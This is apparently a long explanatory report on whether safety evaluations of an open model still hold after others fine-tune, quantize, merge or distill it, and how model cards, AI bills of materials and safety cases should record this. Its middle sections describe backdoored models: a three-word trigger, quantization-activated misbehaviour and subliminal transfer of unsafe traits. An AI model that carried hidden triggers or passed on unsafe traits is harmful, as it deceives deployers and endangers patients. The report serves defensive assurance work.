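B might compress its model by quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, so that C can run it on cheaper machines. The effect on safety, like the effect on mathematics scores, is hard to predict. *Silent Alarm* (2026) says that quantization usually harms safety but can also strengthen refusals, and that storing weights in 4 bits sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites audits that found changes in both directions. It also cites evidence that individual answers can flip while overall accuracy stays the same, so B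 can't rely on an unchanged benchmark score to show that the model still behaves the same way.

An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once it is quantized. E would have missed this because it ran A's model at its published 16-bit precision. If C plans to run a 4-bit file, the model should be tested in that form.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Some developers use it to restore safety. Wang and colleagues tried one such method, SafeMERGE, on fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. It cut the attack success rate, averaged over two benchmarks, from 47.46% to 37.75%, still slightly above the original model's 35.4%. SafeMERGE deliberately blends in a safer component, so this is weak evidence about merges done for other reasons. If B merged its model with one that is better at Spanish, a safety report on either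 parent would not cover the merged model.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The student is a separate model, so E's result for the teacher wouldn't apply to it, even though the student can inherit some of the teacher's behaviour.

A student model can inherit some resistance to fine-tuning from its teacher. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher whose developers had built safety into its original training instead of adding it at the end. The student wrote answers, and the teacher's word-by-word predictions were used to correct them. Later fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on the student by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for a model that had received only ordinary safety training. Because attacks still succeeded more often after fine-tuning, the student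 needed a new test.

A student can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
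3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Anyone who inspected the training data would find only numbers. The teacher's preference seems to affect which numbers it picks, and a student that learns to imitate those choices can acquire the preference too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models, Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in another, OLMo.

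Researchers disagree about some of the conditions that subliminal learning needs:

- **Related models.** When the teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, typically by 35.3 points. When their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed, 19% did, and the typical gain was 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that a shared origin isn't necessary, though in this experiment it clearly helped. It gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.
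- **The training method.** Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get it when training a whole model, so B shouldn't treat full fine-tuning as a protection.
- **Similar prompts.** In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. A test that leaves out C's system prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

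Most of this work studies small models and preferences for particular animals, but harmful traits can spread too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that students trained on filtered data from misaligned teachers became misaligned, though less so than their teachers. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student agent learned its teacher's unsafe preference for one command that changes file permissions, even though the researchers had removed the telltale keywords.

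This would matter to B if it had used a language model to write extra practice interviews or to paraphrase real ones. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that even faithful paraphrases can pass on a preference of the model that wrote them. It suggests that filtering the text isn't enough, but that recording where the data came from and testing the model that generated it may still work. B should name any model that wrote part of its training data, especially if that model is related to A's.

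### What stays true, what needs a new test, and what B can't test

Upstream results fall into three groups, depending on what B's changes can do to them and what B is able to find out.

| Group | Examples | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the past | What A trained on; E's count of 490 refusals by A's file | Nothing that B does later can change them |
| Behaviour that B can retest | Refusals, accuracy, language ability, invented drug doses | New weights, precision or prompts can change it |
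| Properties beyond B's means | No hidden triggers; no unnoticed trait from a teacher; resistance to weeks of expert attack | B lacks the data, the skills or a practical way to search |

A fact about a model's original training stays true after fine-tuning, but it can mislead readers about the fine-tuned model. If A's training data contained no patient interviews and B then trained the model on thousands of them, B can still report that A's data contained none, but can't write "the model has never seen patient interviews".

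Hidden triggers are the clearest case of a property that B can't test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ordinary refusals and 100 harmful answers to harmful requests that ended in three invented words. On their normal test, the model gave severely harmful answers 4.2% of the time, not much more than the original model's 1.8%. When they added the three words to each request, the rate rose to 63.3%.

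B could hardly find such a trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion three-word sequences, which would take about four years to try at a million a second, and an attacker can also use words that aren't in any dictionary. A matching hash wouldn't help, because A could have built in the trigger before E's test. B can report only that it searched with a particular method and found nothing.

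### Cite, retest or disclaim

B can take each upstream result through the same steps:

1. Write the result as one sentence that names the file, the test and the date. If the source gives only "the model is safe", B has nothing specific enough to pass on.
2. If the sentence describes a past event, cite it and name whoever vouches for it. The sentence should remain about A's model.
3. If it describes behaviour, compare everything that will run with what the evaluator tested. The main file isn't enough, because B might ship a LoRA add-on as a separate file. A's file would still match E's hash, although the combined model is new. Cite the result as current only if the whole configuration and the users match.
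4. If something has changed and the result is a warning, pass the warning on unless a new test shows that the problem has gone. An outdated warning costs C some unnecessary caution, whereas an outdated assurance could hurt a patient.
5. If the result is an assurance, work out whether B could run a test that would reveal a failure. If so, retest the file that B will ship, with C's settings and the original scoring rules.
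6. If B can't run such a test, or decides not to, disclaim the result by stating that B has no evidence about it. B must not disclaim a property that it also advertises.

Applied to some statements that B might have received, the steps give these answers:

| Upstream statement | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Our training data ended in June 2025." | Cite | It describes A's training, which is over |
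| E: "The model refused 490 of our 500 weapons requests." | Retest | B has changed the weights |
| A: "The model sometimes invents drug doses." | Cite as a warning | B has not shown that the problem has gone |
| A: "The model answers medical questions well in Spanish." | Disclaim | B has no Spanish-speaking nurse to mark the answers |
| A: "We did not plant any hidden triggers." | Cite as A's assurance, and disclaim the absence of triggers | B can report what A told it but can't confirm it |

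E keeps its 500 requests secret, so B would have to ask E to run them on the fine-tuned model. If that model refused 465, B should report 465 as its result and give the original model's 490 only for comparison. If it refused 489, B could write that refusals of these direct weapons requests had survived almost unchanged, but it couldn't assume the same about fraud or malware. B should also try some harmless requests, in case the model has started refusing those too.

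Until E or someone else runs the test, B has to mark current refusals as "not covered".

### Does a repair let B skip the test?

Several methods restore refusals after fine-tuning, and some work well on average. Wang and colleagues trained an add-on to bring a deliberately weakened model's behaviour back towards that of a safe one. They then attached it to each fine-tuned model and adjusted its strength with a few safety examples. This cut the average attack success rate from 39.91% to 28.44%, below the rate before fine-tuning, and hardly changed task accuracy.

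Han and Takahashi's repair also helped on average, raising the safety score of the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives by 8.5 points. But it lowered the overall score across all four measures for three of the eight derivatives. SafetyLock, an earlier method they tried on the same models, raised safety by 5.8 points and lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 13.8 points.

B could instead try to prevent the damage by mixing safety examples into its training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to Alpaca, the rate of severely harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better. Hsiung and colleagues had more success with a method that trains in a hidden trigger for safe behaviour. It kept the harmfulness rate at 3.67% after training on Alpaca, close to the original 3.33%, but the rate still reached 27.33% after training on 100 deliberately harmful examples.

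These methods can make B more likely to pass a new test, but none of them would let B inherit E's result without one. We know they worked only because researchers tested the repaired models, and B can't tell from an average whether its own model is an exception. A repair to the weights also produces another new file. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for measuring and repairing this kind of damage, bases its repair advice entirely on damage its own developers caused, and leaves open whether repairs last through repeated fine-tuning. The software is meant for the company that did the fine-tuning, as the party best placed to measure the damage.

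B may be able to inherit a result about a safeguard outside the model. Suppose A also publishes a filter that checks each message before it reaches the model, and B uses the filter unchanged with the same settings. E's finding about which messages the filter blocks still holds for those messages, because B's fine-tuning doesn't affect the filter. A finding about a filter that checks the model's answers is harder to carry over, because the fine-tuned model will produce different answers.

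## What should a fine-tuner or deployer say about the model it received?

Once B has decided which of A's and E's results to cite, retest or disclaim, it has to publish those decisions where C will find them. The usual place is the model card, a document that a developer releases with a model. On Hugging Face, this is the README file in the model's repository.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages. In it, the developer identifies the model and its version and states its intended uses, its intended users and the uses that are out of scope. Listing out-of-scope uses was partly inspired by warning labels on food and toys. The card also covers the data and metrics behind the results, the results themselves (broken down by factors that might affect them, such as age or lighting), ethical considerations and caveats.

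Their example card for a toxic-comment classifier shows why the version matters. Version 1 performed poorly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such text more fairly. Someone who had version 1 but read only version 5's results would not know about the fault. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to update the card with every release.

### Why a copied card describes the wrong model

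If B copies A's card, changes the name and adds a paragraph about nurses, A's test results become claims about B's model. For example, A's card might truthfully say, "This model refused 98% of our evaluator's weapons requests." In B's card, "this model" would mean B's model, which nobody has tested on those requests. Similarly, "We tested" would now mean that B did the testing.

Cards for derivative models often extend the original model's card, according to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). Some developers instead cut too much of it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that cards shrink by about 5,000 characters from a model to its derivative, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that suggests software generated them.

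Many model cards don't identify the model's parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face, and about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the model's origins. The more informative cards often named only the original model. Suppose B fine-tuned A's model on patient interviews, and someone else then fine-tuned B's model. If the new card credited only A, readers wouldn't learn from it that the model had also trained on the interviews.

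### What 500 popular cards contain

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 in their paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
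| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses | 106 | 21.2% |

To measure safety content, they searched the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories from a NIST framework. One matching word was enough to count a card in a category. The most common categories were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (256); and harmful bias (183).

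Some of the keywords are very broad. The weapons list includes any word that starts with "capabilit", and the information security list includes "capabilities", so a card that mentioned "strong coding capabilities" would count in both categories. A card that mentioned a "Python environment" would count under environmental impact. The lists also leave out "jailbreak" and "refusal", so the search could miss a card that covers both thoroughly. The 75.2% seems to come from the same search. It's a rough estimate of how many cards mention risk at all, not of how many report a test.

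*Learning From the Best* (2026), in which people read cards instead of searching them, reported a broadly similar figure. It found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, a sample too small to estimate the share precisely.

Chae and colleagues also describe two weaknesses in the cards' content, though they don't count how often each occurs. Many safety sections give only a general disclaimer, such as "may generate harmful content", and name no test, observed failure or condition. A reader can't tell whether the developer saw the problem in one answer in ten or never looked for it. Developers also rarely disclose which other models influenced theirs, for example by writing its training data or scoring its answers, even though a model can pick up traits from another model's text.

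A model's popularity does not indicate how well its developer documented it. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords in model cards. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards contained more of these keywords than the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

### A card that starts with where the model came from

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight models, in which the model's origins come before its benchmark scores. These are its most useful parts for B:

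- **Upstream models.** The developer names the exact checkpoint it started from and any models it merged in. It also names models that wrote training examples, acted as teachers, served as examples to imitate or scored answers, with an estimate of how much data came from them. There is a separate box for models that only marked tests, since marking doesn't change the weights.
- **Synthetic data.** The developer states whether software wrote any of the training data, which models did so, and whether anyone filtered the results. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer about whether there was any.
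- **Alignment provenance.** For each stage of safety training, the developer discloses whether the feedback came from people or from an AI model. If it came from a model, the developer names the model and gives the share of its feedback that people verified.
- **Tests run.** Direct harmful requests, paraphrases, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks each have their own row. The developer adds the number of test items, the date, and whether people or a model judged the answers. E's 500 requests would fill only the first row of A's card.
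- **Known gaps.** The developer lists failures it has seen, subjects it hasn't tested, and things it can't find out, such as how a closed upstream model behaves.
- **Notice to downstream developers.** The safety properties apply "only to this specific release". Anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card, and should mark which sections are still valid. They may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word.

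Several of the template's items are tick boxes, such as "Avoids medical diagnosis without disclaimers", which B could tick after only one conversation. The template also has no field for a hash of the weights and no consistent way to show whether the author checked a fact or heard it from someone else. B could fill both gaps by adding the hash and marking each line "checked", "relied on" or "not covered".

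Chae and colleagues also propose revising the licence. Of the 500 models, 223 use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that requires people who change files to put notices in those files. The revision would require anyone who distributes a derivative model to state prominently in its model card that they changed the model. To comply, B would have to publish its own card, though A would still have to notice if B didn't.

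### What a bill of materials adds

People read model cards one at a time, whereas a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components in a format that software can search. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that the idea comes from manufacturing. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers models and datasets.

Suppose the hospital runs 40 software products, and A announces that its checkpoint contains a hidden trigger. Somebody would have to read the documents for all 40 if they came only with model cards, but AIBOMs would let the hospital search for A's hash in a few seconds. However, C's assistant runs B's file, which has a different hash, so the search will find the assistant only if B recorded A's checkpoint as the file's ancestor.

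Governments published two sets of guidance on this in 2026. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum elements of a list describing an AI system. They fall into seven groups: the list, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. Each model's entry includes its version, hash, licence, training methods, known limitations and lineage. The producer field can hold several names, so both A and B would appear there. The system's entry includes any outside services that the system sends data to.

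In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies updated their guidance for all software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It says that an author who leaves out required information should state whether it is unknown or withheld. B should do the same in its card, because C can press B for withheld information but has to ask A for information B doesn't have. CISA also wants a new SBOM with every release. Signing an SBOM, like signing an evaluation report, doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

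Both documents are voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that US law already requires an ordinary SBOM for some medical devices.

An AIBOM can also identify data without exposing it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points out that companies often can't or shouldn't put raw data in one. B could instead list a hash of its transcripts, which would keep the patients' words private. An auditor who later visited B could use the hash to confirm that the files B showed them were the ones listed.

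AIBOMs are much less useful for describing behaviour. The G7's performance indicators include resistance to attack, uptime and response time, none of which would show whether the hospital's assistant recognises chest pain. Software can fill in AIBOMs automatically, but it collects what developers have already published, so a vague model card produces an AIBOM with gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every AIBOM had the required basic structure, but fields for limitations, responsible use and other model card details were often empty.

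### When C has only an API

So far, C has had B's model file and could compute its hash. Suppose instead that B keeps the model on its own servers and C sends it patients' messages through an API. The safety card would not help much here, because Chae and colleagues designed it for models that people can download.

C's own document should be a system card. In *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a model card describes a model, a system card describes an assembled system, and an evaluation report describes a particular test. If C gives the assistant a new tool, B's model card may still be accurate while C's system card is out of date.

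| Subject | What C can do | Label in C's system card |
|---|---|---|
| C's instructions, tools and filters | Run the same cases with each one on and off | Checked |
| The hospital's patients | Run a pilot in which a nurse also sees everyone | Checked, once C has done it |
| The assistant's answers | Test them, and record the date and the version name B supplied | Checked, for that date |
| Which weights produced the answers | Cite B | Relied on |
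| Instructions or filters that B adds on its servers | Ask B, and cite the answer | Relied on |
| Training data and the original checkpoint | Cite B's card | Relied on |

The third row is the most fragile, because B could change the model without C noticing. C can catch a large change with fairly little effort by testing the assistant every night on 40 urgent cases drawn at random from its bank, and raising an alarm if it misses four or more. If the assistant still misses 3% of cases, as in C's tests, false alarms will occur on about 3% of nights, or once a month. If the miss rate has risen to 10%, the chance of an alarm is 58% on any one night and 92% within three nights. This test won't detect a small decline, or a change that affects only other behavior, such as how the assistant handles privacy.

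For the rest, C depends on B's answers, so it should put its questions in writing before it signs a contract:

1. Which fixed version will we get, and how much notice will you give before you change or retire it?
2. What is the hash of that version's file, and which checkpoint did you start from?
3. Do you add instructions, filters or a router, and will you tell us when they change?
4. Which other models wrote or scored your training data?
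5. Which of the upstream test results you cite have you repeated on this version?
6. Do you store our patients' messages or train on them?
7. Where you can't answer, is the information unknown to you, withheld, or the result of a test that nobody ran?

For higher-risk uses, Morgan Lewis suggests considering a contract that requires the supplier to update its AIBOM promptly when a model, dataset or component changes. C should also get permission to publish B's answers, so that the hospital can read them instead of relying on C's account.

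### B's card, line by line

Suppose B has copied A's card and added some lines of its own. The table shows how B could rewrite the vaguest ones.

| Vague line | Rewritten line | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Based on A's open model." | "We started from the file whose SHA-256 hash begins 4b1f90c2, and our download matched the full hash in E's report." | Checked |
| "Fine-tuned on high-quality, anonymised clinical data." | "We trained it on 6,200 transcripts of nurse interviews, all in English. Our software removed names and record numbers, and we found none in a random sample of 300 cleaned transcripts." | Checked |
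| "Excellent medical performance." | "In 200 practice interviews in English, a nurse judged the model's next question suitable in 181." | Checked |
| "Refused 98% of weapons requests." | "E reports that A's original model refused 490 of 500 direct weapons requests." | Relied on |
| (same line) | "Nobody has sent those requests to our model." | Not covered |
| "May produce inaccurate content." | "A warns that its model sometimes invents drug doses." | Relied on |
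| (same line) | "We have not tested whether our model still does." | Not covered |
| "Multilingual." | "We have not tested any language except English." | Not covered |
| "Built responsibly." | "We do not know whether another company's model wrote or scored A's training data. We asked A on 2 June 2026 and have had no answer." | Not covered |

B had to split two of the lines because each combined something B had been told with something nobody has tested. The line about anonymised data is marked "checked", but finding no names in 300 transcripts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, so about 60 of the 6,200 could still contain a name. B should print that figure too, because C has promised the hospital that the assistant retains no patient's identity.

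The intended use needs no label, because it is B's decision and not a finding. B could write: "Use this model to collect symptoms before a nurse sees the patient. Do not use it to diagnose or to suggest doses."

### C's product claim, phrase by phrase

C's website advertises "clinically trained AI that safely triages every patient, in any language, day and night, with complete privacy", and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

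| Phrase | Replacement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Clinically trained" | "Firm B trained the model on transcripts of nurse interviews." | Relied on |
| "Safely triages" | "In our tests, it referred 388 of 400 simulated urgent cases to a nurse and missed 12." | Checked |
| "Every patient" | "We have not tested it with real patients or measured how often it refers people who do not need a nurse." | Not covered |
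| "In any language" | "We have tested it only in English. Send patients who write in other languages straight to a nurse." | Not covered |
| "Day and night" | "Use it only while a nurse is on duty at the desk." | None, since this is a condition of use |
| "Complete privacy" | "In 300 simulated conversations, it disclosed no other patient's appointments. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100." | Checked |

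C's marketing staff will probably want something shorter. They might suggest the modest-sounding "helps nurses spot urgent patients sooner", but nobody has measured whether nurses do spot them sooner. "An intake assistant for English-speaking patients, tested on 400 simulated urgent cases" is nearly as short, and C has evidence for all of it. The table can go directly below.

### Is disclosure worth the effort?

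One objection is that disclosure is too burdensome. Chae and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that mandatory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often create burdens without informing anyone. They reply that model cards have more technically capable readers than consumer notices, and that developers who disclose too little invite stricter regulation. The first reply works for B's card, which C's engineers will read, but not for C's website, which a hospital manager has to understand.

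B already knew most of what went into its rewritten card. It only had to pay a nurse to mark 200 interviews and someone to read 300 transcripts. The full safety card would take longer. It runs to several pages, although Chae and colleagues themselves warn against giving developers too many items. A small firm could start with the upstream models, the tests and the known gaps.

There is little evidence on whether anyone reads the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, whereas Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and safety keywords. The two studies measured different things, and neither shows whether anyone chose a safer model because of a card. But a card or an AIBOM can be useful even if nobody reads it before buying. When someone discovers a faulty checkpoint, the hospital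 needs to know which of its products contain it, which requires records made beforehand.

The strongest objection is that developers report only what flatters them. Mitchell and colleagues conceded this from the start, writing that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon. Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure becomes harder when a developer's card, use policy and licence all have to agree. This argument seems weak to us because the same company can write all three. We find their other suggestion, outside audits and checks by the sites that host models, more convincing.

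Specific wording also makes a card easier to check. Nobody can disprove "excellent medical performance", but C could give B's 200 practice interviews to its own nurse and see whether she also approves of about 181 questions. A dishonest firm could still leave out its worst results, and a reader couldn't tell that anything was missing. Under CISA's guidance, a buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential information. C could apply the same rule to B's card and refuse to license the model until B fills every blank with a result, "unknown", "withheld" or "not tested". B could still lie, but it could no longer mislead C by leaving a field empty.

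## How does a safety case carry assumptions from one party to another?

Once B has filled every blank in its card, the hospital has E's count, B's statements and C's simulations. None of these findings is enough on its own for the hospital to decide whether to put the assistant at the intake desk. C can connect them in a safety case, a structured argument that the assistant is safe enough for that desk. C has to explain how the findings support that conclusion and state its assumptions.

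*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, a public inquiry called for safety cases that operators would update regularly and after any major change (McGeorge and Glomsrud, *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, 2024).

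Engineers need an argument because tests alone can rarely establish that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of an airliner, whose critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours is only about 50%. They would therefore have to test an airliner's critical system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. But if the argument gives them good reason to be 95% confident, before testing, that the system contains no critical faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction about roughly ten times as many hours.

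### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "version 1.3 of the assistant is acceptably safe for collecting symptoms at this hospital's intake desk". That is too broad to test, so C divides it into sub-claims. C might write one for each hazard, claiming that the assistant flags urgent patients, doesn't reveal private details, and refuses to help visitors do something dangerous. C keeps dividing until each sub-claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

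The argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the sub-claims or evidence below it. Each step usually depends on a condition, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim. When C divides its case by hazard, the side-claim is that C has found all the hazards that matter. If nobody at C thought of a patient who collapses while still typing, the case has a gap that more referral tests will not fill.

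Many authors draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In the version of Goal Structuring Notation that McGeorge and Glomsrud use, a rectangle holds a claim and a parallelogram holds the strategy for supporting it, such as "argue over each hazard". An oval marked J holds the justification for that strategy, and a context box describes the system and its surroundings. Another notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, uses fewer kinds of symbol.

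Bloomfield and Rushby require every branch to end in evidence, a marked assumption, a reference to a separate case, or a doubt that the author has openly accepted. These endings fit the labels in a scope statement fairly well. Evidence that C gathered is "checked", and an assumption about B's work or a reference to B's own case is "relied on". Anything outside the stated context, such as patients who write in Spanish, is "not covered".

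They also separate a claim about something measured, such as C's 388 referrals, from a claim about something useful, such as "the assistant flags enough of this hospital's urgent patients". C must justify inferring the second claim from the first.

### Safe for whom, and compared with what?

Feakins and colleagues use a definition under which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Suppose the assistant misses 3% of urgent patients. That might be tolerable if a nurse walks round the waiting room every ten minutes, but not if patients wait in an unwatched corridor. The software is the same in both places, so "the assistant is safe" is neither true nor false until C names the place.

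Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, since no design removes all of it. Under the British safety regulation principle "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner of a risk keeps reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, then decides whether to accept what remains. For the intake desk, that decision belongs to the hospital. C can recommend a limit, but it profits from the sale and its staff won't face the risk in the waiting room.

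A claim that an AI system is "no worse than what we have now" needs a measurement of how well the current system performs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often compare an AI system with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. If the hospital has never counted how many urgent patients its paper form misses, it needs to count them before C can claim to match the form.

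### Joining the parties' cases with contracts

C can't write the whole case, because it doesn't know how A and B work. McGeorge and Glomsrud split a case into modules that different specialists can write separately. Each module has a contract, made up of assumptions and a guarantee. The module's author argues only that the guarantee holds if the assumptions do. A chip maker does much the same when it develops a chip without knowing which car will use it.

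Separate modules cover the connections. If C assumes something about B's model, somebody has to argue that B's guarantee implies C's assumption. When B changes its model, B revises its own module and C rechecks the connection. C's internal argument can stay the same as long as the new guarantee still implies the assumption. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this method to AI agents. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for instance, an assessor can follow the links from that policy to every contract that depends on it.

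The hospital's case might have these contracts:

| Module | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A's original model | The file whose hash begins 4b1f90c2 refuses most direct weapons requests in plain chat, as E found | Nobody has changed the weights or added instructions, tools or filters |
| B's fine-tuned model | It asks suitable questions about symptoms, and B removed names and record numbers from its training transcripts | Patients write in English, and a nurse sees them afterwards |
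| C's assistant | It flags enough urgent patients, reveals nobody's private details and refuses dangerous requests | The model has learned no patient's identity, the model refuses dangerous requests, and a nurse is at the desk |
| The hospital's desk | A nurse is on duty from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. | C gives notice before it updates the assistant |

Every row could be true and the case could still fail, because three of the connections don't hold.

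The hospital guarantees a nurse for sixteen hours a day, but C assumes one whenever the assistant is running. The hospital can fix this mismatch by switching the assistant off at 11 p.m.

B guarantees that it removed names and record numbers, but C needs the model to have learned nobody's identity. A transcript can identify a patient without naming her, for example by mentioning that she is the town's only vet. B and C might both call such transcripts "anonymised" and not notice that they mean different things until somebody tried to write the argument connecting B's guarantee to C's requirement.

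The connection between A and C is the weakest. C assumes that the model inside its assistant refuses dangerous requests, but A guarantees refusals only if nobody has changed the weights or added instructions, and B and C have done both. To rely on A's guarantee, C would have to argue that if A's file refuses in plain chat, B's file refuses under C's instructions, and experiments on fine-tuning give no good basis for that. A's guarantee also concerns weapons, while a visitor to a hospital might ask how to poison a relative. C can repair the case by writing its own dangerous requests and testing the finished assistant on them. It would then have its own evidence and no longer need A's guarantee.

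Contracts have limits when the components are AI models. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals for safety cases that cover a single stage, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages of AI development affect one another. A contract, like a carve-out, therefore suits B's records better than the assistant's behaviour.

### Three strong premises and a weak one

Suppose C has repaired the connection with A and the hospital has agreed to switch the assistant off at night. The top claim now needs four premises. C has checked three of them: the assistant flags enough urgent patients, doesn't disclose appointments, and refuses dangerous requests. C relies on B's word for the fourth, that the assistant won't reveal any patient from B's training data. C is 98% confident in each of the first three premises and 80% confident in the fourth. These figures are degrees of belief that a claim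 is true, not success rates. For example, C can be 98% confident that the assistant flags at least 95% of urgent patients.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call one minus the confidence in a claim its doubt. If the conclusion needs every premise, it can't be more probable than the least probable one. If the premises together are enough to establish it, it can be false only when at least one of them is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their doubts. So, where pᵢ is the confidence in each premise,

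1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(conclusion) ≤ min pᵢ

C's doubts about the four premises are 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20, which add up to 0.26. Its confidence in the conclusion is therefore between 0.74 and 0.80. If the premises are independent, that confidence is the product of its confidence in each premise, about 0.75.

| What C does next | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Tests until it is certain of the three premises it checked | 0.80 | 0.80 |
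| Pays an auditor to examine B's transcripts, which raises the fourth premise to 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Even unlimited testing of its own product can't get C above 0.80. (The assistant might still keep B's patients private if B left their names in. The upper bound limits how far this argument supports the conclusion.)

C could also look for a second reason to believe the fourth premise by spending two weeks trying to make the assistant repeat its training transcripts. Suppose that failing to do so would by itself make C 80% confident in the premise. If B's cleaning and C's test have unrelated weaknesses, the 20% doubts left by each multiply to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and C's confidence rises to 96%. If both would miss the same cases, such as the vet with the llama bite, the test might add nothing.

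The lower bound on overall confidence falls quickly as a case grows. With 2% doubt about each premise, it reaches zero at 50 premises. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that for a seven-component fragment of a published case, the case's author would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences throughout a case, but no longer do, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always very low and takes little account of how the premises relate to each other. They still multiply confidences when premises build on one another, as in Barrett and colleagues' fragment, where somebody must detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case, and then take the system offline. For a case divided by hazard, they prefer a weighted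 average. With equal weights, C's four premises would average 0.935, which estimates how much of the total concern C has dealt with. But a hospital that needs all four claims to be true should use the bounds, because the average partly hides the weak premise.

### Published cases for frontier AI

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It is one of the most detailed templates, published by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. It uses an inability argument (the model can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards). A developer with a more capable model could instead make a control argument (the safeguards prevent the harm) or a trustworthiness argument (the model could cause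 harm but reliably won't).

The template proceeds in steps:

1. It divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to monitor for novel ones and respond.
2. It divides conventional attacks by attacker, method and target. One example is a person without technical skills who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
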